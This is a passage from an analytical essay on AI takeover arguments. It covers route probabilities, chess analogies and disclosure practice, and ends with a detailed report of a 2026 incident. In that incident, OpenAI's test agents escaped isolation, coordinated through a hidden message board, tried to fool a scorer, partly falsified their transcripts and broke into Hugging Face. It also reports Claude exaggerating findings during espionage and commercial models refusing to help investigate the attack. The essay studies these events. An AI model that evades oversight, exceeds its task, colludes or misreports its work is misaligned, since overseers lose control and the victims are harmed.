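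The result depends heavily on the 10% figure. At 1% each, five routes give only about 5%, and a defender who declines to describe the routes will struggle to show which figure is closer to the truth. The routes must also lead to the same outcome. Sotala counts any AI disaster that could kill ten million people or more, and in one of his scenarios, the "wars of the desperate AIs", people eventually contain the AIs. That would be a catastrophe but not a takeover, so it can't be one of the five.

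### What if the routes share a step?

The formula also fails if the routes have a step in common. Suppose all five need the AI to stay undetected until it is too late to stop it, and the chance of this is 20%. If it succeeds, each route then works half the time, independently of the others. Every route still has a 10% chance, because 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, but the total is now

0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵) ≈ 19%.

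| | No shared step | One shared step |
|---|---|---|
| Five routes | 41.0% | 19.4% |
| Twenty routes | 87.8% | Just under 20% |
| Five routes, one of them blocked | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| Five routes, shared step half as likely | Does not apply | 9.7% |

Every route requires the AI to stay hidden, so adding routes can't raise the chance of takeover above the chance that it stays hidden. Blocking a single route would barely reduce the danger, but defenders could halve it by halving the AI's chance of staying hidden.

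Most of the AIs in the hacking-centred stories depend on going unnoticed, including Karnofsky's AIs, Shah and colleagues' hacker and Clymer's U3. Gwern's Clippy needs less secrecy, since people are already studying its program while it is still spreading, but even Clippy goes unnoticed for its first day. Many of these AIs also need electricity and working computers after they defeat people, whatever method they used.

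Sotala's scenarios are more varied. In his "classic" takeover, the AI gathers resources in secret, and in another scenario, an AI that advises Google quietly sabotages other companies' AI projects. But in his gradual takeover, people openly hand over one decision after another because the AIs are useful and profitable. If one of the five routes avoids the shared step in this way and still has its 10% chance, the total rises from 19% to about 27%.

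The 20% is also a simplification, because some routes require more secrecy than others. An AI that only has to copy itself to another company's servers may need to stay hidden for an afternoon, while one preparing to attack a hundred power companies may need to stay hidden for months.

Some conditions apply to every route. Sotala's chapter (also published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024) builds on a fault tree by Barrett and Baum, a diagram of the conditions that lead to a failure. In this tree, a catastrophe requires both that an AI has a decisive advantage over humanity and that it behaves dangerously. Each of these requires all three of its own further conditions to hold. Sotala adds ways an AI could become capable enough, but leaves the question of its values to others. Adding routes to power doesn't make the AI more likely to want to use them.

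### Why detail can mislead in both directions

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI will black out a city by breaking into its power company. In 40% of those cases, the AI would get in with a technician's stolen password, and in a quarter of that 40%, it would also strike during a winter storm. A story that includes both details has a 1% chance of coming true, but many readers will find it more convincing than the shorter one because it gives them a cause and a scene to picture.

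Someone who judges the longer story more probable commits the conjunction fallacy, the mistake that people made about Linda the bank teller. For any two events,

*P*(A and B) ≤ *P*(A),

because every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens.

A critic can make the reverse mistake of treating the probability of one story as the probability of its outcome. The story of the password and the storm may have a 1% chance while the blackout itself has a 10% chance. Marcus's figure of one in 26 billion has this problem as well as the ones already mentioned. It is the chance that eight particular steps all happen, and even if his probability for each step were right, AI could take over by a path that skips several of them. Sotala concedes that critics are right to complain about scenarios with "lots of burdensome details", and he turned to a list of alternatives partly to answer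 them.

A critic who demands one complete plot can therefore make any story look far-fetched. It is more useful to ask about a few kinds of route and leave out incidental details.

Defenders who use the disjunctive argument also have to lower their estimate when a critic rules out a route. In the example without a shared step, ruling out one of the five routes lowers the total from 41% to 34%. A defender who names a new route and keeps the same estimate whenever one is ruled out has made the claim untestable.

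### How far does the chess analogy hold?

Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so a program can practise against itself as many times as needed. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, reports that DeepMind's AlphaZero trained for less than 24 hours, without human games, before it decisively beat the best existing chess program. An intruder can rehearse against a copy of the target's software, but not against the people who will be on duty during the attack.

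Chess players also know from the results of many games that Stockfish, a leading chess program, is better than any human. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* puts its rating at 3700, over 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached. We have no such results for conflicts between humanity and a superintelligence, so anyone who uses the chess analogy to show that the AI would win is assuming the superiority that is in dispute.

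The post also makes a good point for the other side. Stockfish beats every human even though it evaluates some positions less accurately than some humans do. An AI could likewise defeat people while being worse than them at some things, which answers the objection that no machine will ever be better at everything.

Even a far stronger player can lose from a bad enough position. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity to a chess amateur facing a grandmaster and concluded that "you just cannot expect to win". The blogger titotal tested that claim in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess* by playing the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces missing. By their ratings, titotal's chance of winning an ordinary game was about one in 1.3 million. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won about half the time. When Stockfish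 was missing only a rook, titotal needed roughly 50 games to win one.

titotal's method was to exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count a full set is worth 39 points, and a set without the queen 30. After both sides have lost their bishops and knights, the score is 27 to 18, so a 30% advantage has become 50%, and the program has fewer pieces left to set traps with. Something similar applies to computer networks. A power company that can run its substations by hand has made the contest simpler, and leaves a clever opponent less to work with.

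Humans did worse in a later match. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 31 games in which a program played without one rook against opponents who were mostly far stronger than titotal. The program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Unlike Stockfish, it used a neural network trained for games with missing pieces. Everyone who beat it played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with over 90%. Even without its queen, the program is competitive in fast games against people close to International Master strength, so titotal would probably have lost to it.

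The program did much worse when its human opponents had more time. Playing without a rook in games of about three minutes a side, it won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters from the world's top 50. In Jerusalem, where the humans had 90 minutes each, it performed about 600 rating points worse. If conflicts with an AI are at all similar, defenders gain a great deal from anything that slows the intruder down.

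These games don't show how many pieces ahead humanity would start. titotal admits this, and says that secrets, betrayal and new technology all favour the more intelligent side. But an AI that people discovered early would face the world's armies while still depending on humans for electricity. A commenter replied that a superintelligence would not reveal the conflict until it was certain to win.

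An AI might not be able to wait that long. Sotala uses a simple model from Carl Shulman, in which *P* is the AI's chance of success, and *S*, *F* and *C* are the values it places on success, failure and continued cooperation. The AI attacks if

*P* × *S* + (1 − *P*) × *F* > *C*.

If an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and cooperation at 20, it attacks once its chance of success exceeds 20%. If it expects a rival AI to take over first, cooperation may be worth only 5, and then any chance above 5% is enough. A rational AI could therefore attack even when it will probably lose.

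### Would a misaligned AI actually win?

Kraus treats this as one of three open questions in Yudkowsky and Soares's case. He begins by observing that intelligence is not the same as power. The fictional AI Sable gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus sees each obstacle as a place where people could make takeover harder. Researchers could treat it as a warning when an AI starts reasoning in a language they can't read. AI companies could guard their models' weights better, and biological laboratories could improve their security. Cheap, fast language models could monitor a more capable AI's messages and memory.

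He also thinks the defenders in the story are implausibly incurious. Intelligence agencies detect Sable's cyberattacks but conclude each time that human hackers are responsible. So even if Sable's break-ins are realistic, the plot depends on investigators repeatedly misidentifying the attacker.

People might also have help from other AIs. Kraus expects that billions of competent AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and some of them might oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans couldn't steer those agents either, and that the agents might collude. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than they think, and needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion. Kokotajlo and Buterin had the same disagreement about defensive AI, and a better estimate of hacking skill wouldn't settle it.

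I think the defenders' best answer is to dispute how weak the AI's starting position would be. *Takeover Not Required*, the essay from MIRI, predicts that people will connect the most capable AI to anything that makes money, saves lives or speeds up research. It describes two investment firms with equally good AIs. One checks every recommendation before acting on it, while the other acts without checking and makes far more money because it trades faster. If most organisations behave like the second firm, the AI won't start at a disadvantage, because people will already have given it control of their resources.

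People may also fail to use the advantages they keep. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the nation's electricity for two minutes in his honour. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so the country voluntarily dimmed its lights for one minute instead. A government that wanted to shut down a suspicious AI that hospitals and banks relied on would meet much stronger resistance.

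Kraus doubts that society would go so far without noticing the danger, because job losses, scams or attacks could alarm people well before superintelligence arrives. Either outcome seems possible, but the defenders can argue for caution without being certain because, as Kraus says, even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

Justifying great confidence would take much more. By Kraus's account, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Reaching that figure would take 51 independent routes, each with a 10% chance of succeeding. If all the routes share a step, that step must be at least 99.5% likely.

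### Is hacking the decisive step?

The any-route reply supports the general claim that a sufficiently capable, misaligned AI could probably find some way to take over, but not the narrower claim that it would do so by hacking, which becomes weaker as the number of possible routes grows. If five independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, there is a 41% chance that at least one works, but any particular route works in only about 24% of those cases. The essay from MIRI relies least on a particular route, since its AIs don't have to seize anything.

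An author could reply that every route includes hacking, perhaps because an AI has to hack to escape its developer's monitoring before it can do anything else. The argument would then depend on hacking, and the author could no longer say that the AI would find another way. The story would need evidence that an AI could escape that monitoring.

Naming routes also helps people design tests and safeguards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says there is a lack of step-by-step accounts of how AI could become a catastrophic threat, and proposes mapping such pathways for this purpose. For example, a power company can check whether a stolen office password would let an intruder reach its substations, but it has no comparable way to prepare for a route that no one has named.

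## Is the detail left out on purpose?

The withheld-detail reply to the hacking objection is that some authors may know a route to takeover and choose not to publish it. They might not want to help attackers, or might fear that readers would think only about blocking the one plan described. They might also expect experts to find mistakes in any detailed account, which would be a reason to leave out detail even if publishing it were safe.

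### What authors have said

It is hard to find a writer of a hacking-centred story who has publicly said that publishing the details would be dangerous or would fix readers on one plan. The closest statement is about persuasion. In 2002, Yudkowsky ran "AI-box" experiments, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to talk another person into letting it out. Both players agreed to reveal only the result. When someone asked to read the conversations, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, refused because people would say that they wouldn't have been convinced. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". A root password gives full control of a computer, so the joke is a version of the worry about helping attackers.

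His serious reason applies to hacking too. Suppose a story has an AI enter a power company through its mail server. A reader who knows how to protect mail servers may decide that the danger is over, although the AI could have used a stolen password instead. But a writer can avoid this by naming several routes rather than leaving them all out.

Yudkowsky published his results but not his method. He won two games for stakes of $10 and $20, then won one and lost two when people offered him much more money. Critics want roughly the same from people who write hacking stories, a success rate without a method. But nobody else could check Yudkowsky's three wins in five games. Ron Garret, a commenter on LessWrong, pointed out that one player could pay the other to report a win. Lutes, another commenter, saw clear benefits in publicising the human weakness that the winning player had exploited, even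 if readers would underestimate it in hindsight.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a more ordinary explanation for the missing detail. Asked in an online question session why people had written so few concrete accounts of how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, he offered five guesses, none of which was that the detail would be dangerous. He said that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong, that it isn't clear what anyone would do with such a story, and that writing one is slow, hard work. He also said that many people who think about the future expect AI to advance so quickly that they see little to describe. Finally, he said that any detailed story written in a reasonable time will contain something obviously wrong to a reader with the right background. He thought this was very demoralising, especially when critics might use the mistake to dismiss the author's whole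 view.

An author with an independent 90% chance of getting each of 20 technical details right has about a 12% chance of getting them all right. For example, a cryptography researcher objected to the imaginary currency in Gwern's story. But the fear of mistakes explains why authors leave out technical details better than it explains why they leave out estimates. An author who isn't sure how long a break-in would take can write "between two weeks and a year", and experts will find that harder to ridicule than a security flaw that couldn't exist.

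The author may also have nothing to withhold. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, finds the current arguments on both sides weak, more because the problem is hard than because the work is poor. If he is right, many takeover stories lack details because nobody knows them. Readers can't tell these gaps from deliberate omissions, so a missing detail isn't evidence that the author has a workable plan.

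### What has to stay secret?

A story shouldn't include a working method of breaking into a real power company's control system. Even naming the vulnerable program can be risky, because it shows other people where to look. But an author can usually state the kind of target, how long the attacks take, how often they succeed and how the defenders would probably respond without helping an attacker. For example, a reader can't break into anything after learning that an AI would attack regional power companies, take about three months over each, and fail at most of them. Knowing that the companies would probably switch to manual control doesn't help an attacker much either. There are exceptions, such as a high success rate against a kind of target that only two or three organisations in the world match. Dean's forecast for *AI 2027* gives odds and dates without describing any exploits.

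Many takeover stories are set in the future, when the AI attacks software that nobody has written yet, so their authors can't be hiding flaws in it. An author also can't hide a flaw that the AI is supposed to find but no human has noticed. The reply that the detail is left out on purpose therefore covers only weaknesses that exist now and that the author knows about. It also fits awkwardly with the claim that nobody can predict how a superintelligence would take over, since an author can't keep secret a method they can't predict. The author could still be hiding a cruder plan that would work today.

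Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of zero-days, show how much researchers can publish while keeping exploits secret. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, had to leave out most of what the model found, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws. They still gave these figures:

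- In one run on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos hijacked ten fully updated targets so completely that it could choose what they did next.
- Mythos wrote working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine 181 times. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had managed it twice in several hundred attempts.
- A search for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD took 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.
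- Mythos took less than a day, at a cost of less than $2,000, to build one exploit that gives an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine.

Carlini and colleagues qualify the Firefox figure by noting that Mozilla had already fixed the flaws and that the test left out the browser's sandbox, which limits what a hijacked part of the browser can do. The 72.4% success rate that CSIS reports is exactly 181 out of 250, so it probably comes from this test rather than from attacks on complete browsers.

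Carlini and colleagues also report a failure. Mythos found a flaw in a program that keeps different cloud customers' virtual machines apart, but it couldn't build a working exploit. They don't name the program, but they say a customer could easily use the flaw to crash the host computer. A takeover story with this much detail about each important break-in would answer most of the objection.

### How coordinated disclosure works

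Security researchers regularly have to decide when to publish something dangerous. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw first tells the program's maintainers privately. The maintainers then have a fixed period to repair it, after which the researcher publishes the details. Publishing immediately would help attackers before anyone could install a fix. Without a deadline, the maintainers could leave the flaw in place for years without their customers knowing.

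Anthropic sorts the flaws that Mythos finds and has security professionals check the most serious ones before it contacts the maintainers, who might otherwise receive more reports than they could handle. It promises to publish the details of the flaws it has described within 135 days of reporting them.

People who write takeover stories can't always follow this procedure. A writer who realises that a stolen office password would let an intruder reach the substations of many power companies would have to warn all of them, and some might need years to rebuild their networks. The writer could then reasonably keep quiet for longer than 135 days. But a writer who warns nobody and never sets a date for disclosure leaves the weakness in place and asks for readers' trust indefinitely.

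### Checking a claim while its content stays secret

One solution is to show the secret to a trusted third party. Professionals hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of Mythos's vulnerability reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98%. Because Anthropic pays these reviewers, an outside reader might put more trust in a maintainer who confirms a flaw and fixes it. Someone writing a takeover story could similarly show a break-in plan to several security engineers, who would publish their estimate of how likely it is to work but not the plan itself.

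Another solution is to publish a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone with the file can calculate the same string, but nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string. An author can therefore publish the hash today and the file next year. Readers can then calculate the file's hash themselves, and if it matches, they know the author had that exact file a year earlier.

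Anthropic used a hash function called SHA-3 with an output of 224 bits, which allows about 2.7 × 10⁶⁷ different hashes. An author who wanted to cheat could try to prepare two files with the same hash, one for each way things might turn out. This would take roughly

2¹¹² ≈ 5 × 10³³

attempts, far more than any computer could make. A very short secret needs extra care, however. If the file contained only the name of a program, a reader could hash the names of well-known programs until one matched. Adding a long string of random characters to the file prevents this.

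On 7 April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published 15 hashes of reports and exploits, including attacks on web browsers, a phone's lock screen and cryptography software. In a separate announcement that day, Anthropic promised to reveal the details after a fix was in place. By 17 July, it had not yet published the documents behind any of the 15 hashes. Its timetable allowed this, because the deadline for flaws it had reported by 7 April was 20 August.

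A hash proves very little until the author publishes the file. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files could be empty, and that leaving out details makes some of their claims hard to verify. Even a matching file only proves that the author wrote it before publishing the hash, so somebody still has to test whether the exploit works. But the hash stops the author from changing the claim to suit later events. For a takeover story, this would answer part of the complaint that the story can't be tested, provided the author also set a date for publishing the file.

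### The demand for a proof of concept

Hackers have a rude rule, "PoC or GTFO", for people who claim to have found a flaw but can't demonstrate it. PoC stands for proof of concept, a working demonstration, and GTFO tells anyone without one to leave. Hackers also named a journal after the rule.

The LessWrong post *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends a similar rule for AI safety, which its author thinks relies too much on verbal argument. The post warns that it is far too easy to invent an attack that an ordinary software engineer will believe. Such attacks usually fail because of small details that the defenders have considered and the inventor hasn't. The post calls this "seeing ghosts", a chess term for worrying about attacks that don't exist.

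Its main example is an imaginary conversation about fingerd, a network program from the 1980s. A guest at a party tells the programmer that an attacker could overwrite the program's instructions by sending a message too long for the memory set aside for it. They agree to make the instructions read-only. The guest was right that fingerd was vulnerable, but years later an attacker exploits it in a different way and brings down most of the internet.

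In a second version, the programmer demands a demonstration. The guest spends eight weeks on one and learns that the first idea was mistaken. The sample program sets aside 64 bytes for a password, and 800 bytes further on it stores the four-byte address where it will continue running. A message of 64 + 800 + 4 = 868 bytes can replace that address, so an attacker can make the program run code hidden in the message. Knowing this, the programmer and guest can stop the attack by forbidding the computer from running anything stored in that part of memory. According to the post, attackers would eventually get around this defence too.

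Vague hacking stories are of little use to defenders, even when they are right. A power company that reads only that an AI will "hack the grid" may spend money fixing the wrong weakness.

Commenters pointed out that the rule can also mislead. A demonstration proves that a hole exists, but a system may be unsafe even if nobody has demonstrated a way in. One commenter noted that a list of speculative threats will include some that aren't real, while a list of demonstrated exploits will leave out some that are. A company that claims its network is secure needs its own evidence and can't rely on its critics' failure to break in.

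Security teams don't always wait for a demonstration either. Mozilla's developers fixed crashes that showed signs of memory corruption because they presumed that someone could exploit at least some of them with enough effort. The post's defenders replied that Mozilla could presume this because hackers had already turned tens of thousands of similar bugs into working attacks, whereas alignment researchers have no comparable record. This reply helps hacking-centred stories because, although there is no record of AIs seizing power, there is a long one of people breaking in through stolen passwords and infected updates. An author can rely on that record for ordinary break-ins without demonstrating anything new, but not for breaking into hundreds of well-guarded networks at the same moment.

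Another commenter, who had just tried GPT-4, complained that perhaps only 1,000 to 10,000 people in the world had the equipment to produce a useful demonstration. This is now less of a problem for the hacking itself. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. But those engineers worked at Anthropic, which gave only selected partners access to the model, so most outsiders couldn't repeat the test.

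Demonstrating the later steps of a takeover story would be as dangerous as the steps themselves. One commenter didn't want a proof-of-concept misaligned superintelligence and suggested the milder rule that people without a demonstration should admit they are unsure. This suits takeover stories much better than requiring a demonstration. An author who can't show that an AI could disable an army's network can still admit this and give a wide range for the probability that it could.

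### The dispute over GTG-1002

A real intrusion can attract the same complaints as a story. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) announced that the company had detected a spying operation in mid-September and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, Anthropic described the targets as large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

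The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to work for a security company and dividing the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. According to *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the technical steps, and the hackers stole sensitive information from several targets. SC Media puts the success rate at roughly 10% to 17%, which would be three to five out of 30 organisations. Anthropic also said that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made up data.

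Anthropic had disclosed the kinds of target, a rough success rate and some of the failures, which is more than most takeover stories contain, but security researchers still objected to how much was missing. The company didn't name the victims or explain how it had detected the operation and linked it to China. It also published no indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other organisations can search for in their own logs. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont said the report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the hackers had used ordinary tools that existing defences could detect. The news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database.

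Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but wanted to know which tasks the AI had really sped up, where it had made things up, and how often humans had to step in. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, answers some of these questions in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the hardest part was building the software that directed Claude, which humans did. An operator then entered a target and clicked a button. A human had to review Claude's findings before it could start testing for ways in, and Anthropic's diagram of the attack shows at least four such reviews. Klein estimated that without Claude, the same work would have taken a team of about ten people.

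He also said that Anthropic had given the indicators to technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but hadn't wanted to make them public. This lets trusted third parties check the evidence, although it doesn't help organisations outside the agreements. There can be a good reason to keep indicators private, since hackers who see their server addresses in public will switch to new ones. Klein held back some of the evidence about China too, but said that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday.

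The missing details didn't show that the attack was invented, and in 2026 CSIS counted it among the first confirmed cases of its kind. But secrecy explains only some of the gaps. Publishing how often humans had to correct Claude wouldn't have helped another hacker much, and Klein described the human reviews to a journalist without revealing an exploit. Anthropic could have included this information in its original report, much as OpenAI and outside investigators published accounts of the agents' behavior after the Hugging Face intrusion.

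## What did the AI intrusions of 2026 show?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by running commands on a computer. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it still didn't know whose agents they were. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. On the same day, three outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

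These accounts answer most of the questions that takeover stories leave open. But the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do much of the reading. They didn't notice the model lying to them but couldn't rule it out. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticized OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

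### A test that some agents couldn't pass

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working exploit. The agent proves success by submitting a flag, a piece of data hidden inside the target. The set includes 198 tasks that no model has ever solved, many of which are probably impossible because the flaw doesn't allow an exploit. OpenAI found that these unsolved tasks made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

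On 7 July, OpenAI's researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents with some of their usual safeguards switched off, so the test would measure their full ability. The researchers meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. But the agents shared a server that supplied them with software packages, and on 8 July some reached the internet through it. Others discovered they could leave messages on the server, and about 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

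The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that a scoring program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw, so they didn't think they could use the flags. OpenAI wasn't running such a check, and as Wijk and colleagues point out, the agents could have had a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the check, which led to the attack on Hugging Face.

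The accounts disagree about what the agents were after. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face, which believed they wanted to steal the test solutions. Wijk and the other investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since many of the agents were already confident that their own task had no solution. The investigators' explanation is better supported because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its systems.

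### What the agents reached

On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, an agent extracted private files from one of the company's servers, including credentials for the systems that run the service. At about 16:00 UTC, another agent ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling a single program there to having administrator rights over several groups of servers.

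The agents began searching for Hugging Face credentials at about 08:00 on 9 July and ran their first command inside the company about 56 hours later. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 spent 19 months preparing. The comparison makes the agents look more capable than it should, because Hugging Face lets strangers upload datasets that its servers open automatically, and a power company has no reason to offer such a service.

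By OpenAI's count, the agents:

- ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, and took full control of at least one machine
- collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code and internal messaging
- downloaded four private collections of source code
- copied private test material, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the Italian firm noze, summarises a report that Hugging Face published on 27 July. According to this summary, the agents took control of 11 machines and could reach 181 devices on the company's private network. They also got into five datasets of solutions to ExploitGym and a similar test. But they read the internal database without changing it, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its customers use. One agent proposed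 a change to private source code, but nobody accepted it.

OpenAI concludes that agents can successfully attack "hardened production environments", but Hugging Face's timeline doesn't support the word "hardened". The agents gained their widest access through an account that mistakenly had administrator rights over several groups of servers. They also found two keys that a hijacked server could read, one for creating valid logins and one for the private network. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* says that once the agents could run commands, they advanced mostly by using exposed credentials, and that only the attacker's speed and independence were new.

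Carelessness was only part of the explanation. The agents also found and used several zero-days in OpenAI's package server. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the release notes for a later version of that software credit OpenAI's staff with reporting eight vulnerabilities. The mistakes at Hugging Face are also common, and many banks and ministries probably make them. The attack is good evidence of what such agents can do to an ordinary technology company, but much weaker evidence of what they can do to an army's command system or a safety-critical controller.

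### Which attempts failed?

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Anzenna's *The agent was cheating on a test* warns against dividing the successes by that number to get a success rate. The first 4,914 took place over two days, before the agents had touched Hugging Face. The remaining 12,700 or so include looking around, moving data and cleaning up as well as attempts to get in. Hugging Face says only that thousands of attempts failed, and that the successful path was hard to spot among them.

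Some of the individual failures are informative:

- Agents tried to open new Hugging Face accounts, and OpenAI has seen no sign that any succeeded.
- An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took over one server, but Hugging Face's access controls stopped it from reading the secrets of the wider group.
- Agents searched Hugging Face's network for a connection to the machines used in their own test and found none.
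- An agent replaced a trusted program in OpenAI's package server with its own version, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other task had run it.

The agents also failed to achieve their goal. Wijk and colleagues found that by 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer, although OpenAI writes that they completed their objectives. The agents had learned to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this, but they could not remove earlier evidence that they had calculated the flag.

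An author can't calculate a success rate from this attack, because it involved one main victim and nobody has published a count of the other organisations the agents tried. OpenAI reports that the agents used a customer's exposed account at another company for storage and hijacked a customer's application at Modal, a cloud provider, to use as a base. Both helped the agents reach Hugging Face, so counting them as separate successes would make the agents look more reliable than the evidence shows.

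### How far did the agents cooperate?

About 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly. A few agents took charge and handed out assignments. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to find out something useful for the rest.

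Karnofsky's scenario of worldwide infiltration depends on AIs coordinating against humans, and nobody could point to a large example of that when he wrote in 2022. In 2026, hundreds of agents coordinated within days, through a channel that their makers had tried to deny them. But nearly all were copies of one model, working on the same kind of task and facing the same obstacle. The scenario also requires the defenders' AIs to change sides, and no AI working for Hugging Face did that.

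In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, many agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused. This contradicts early reports suggesting that the agents hadn't understood what they were doing, such as Fortune's (2026) report in July that they may not even have considered it cheating. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may still be right, since the agents had nothing to gain from breaking Hugging Face.

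### Who noticed, and how did it end?

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort real alarms from routine ones, flagged the break-in. By noze's account, several security tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody connected them while it was under way. The company shut the agents out on 13 July. They had been inside for roughly two and a half days, according to the company's report, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

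Hugging Face then needed an AI to read the attackers' logs. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. In *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander says people made too much of this, because GLM-5.2 only read the records afterwards and didn't identify the culprit. He is right about GLM-5.2, but the system that raised the alarm also relied on a language model. This partly supports Timothy B. Lee's argument that people facing a hostile AI would have AIs of their own, although the help came after the agents had copied what they were looking for.

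Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face shut them out. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think something outside the agents' control ended their runs, but don't know what. Some of the agents still running the next day noticed that their credentials no longer worked and decided to wait. One told the others that its login had stopped working.

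The agents ran on OpenAI's computers the whole time. They had left programs on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds, but these were simple scripts that couldn't plan. Unlike Clippy and U3, the agents hadn't copied themselves anywhere else, and something at OpenAI apparently stopped many of them at once, perhaps unintentionally.

OpenAI took much longer to understand what was happening. As early as May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

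| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert that agents were scanning the research network | Advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Signs of an administrator-level break-in on the package server, after an outage | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, then set up a fresh one |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
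| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity connected with the package server | Began an investigation |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files | Warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered through that last exchange that it was probably responsible. Twelve days had passed since the agents first reached the internet. Security specialists had good reason to read the episode as an "incident response failure", the phrase used in the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026).

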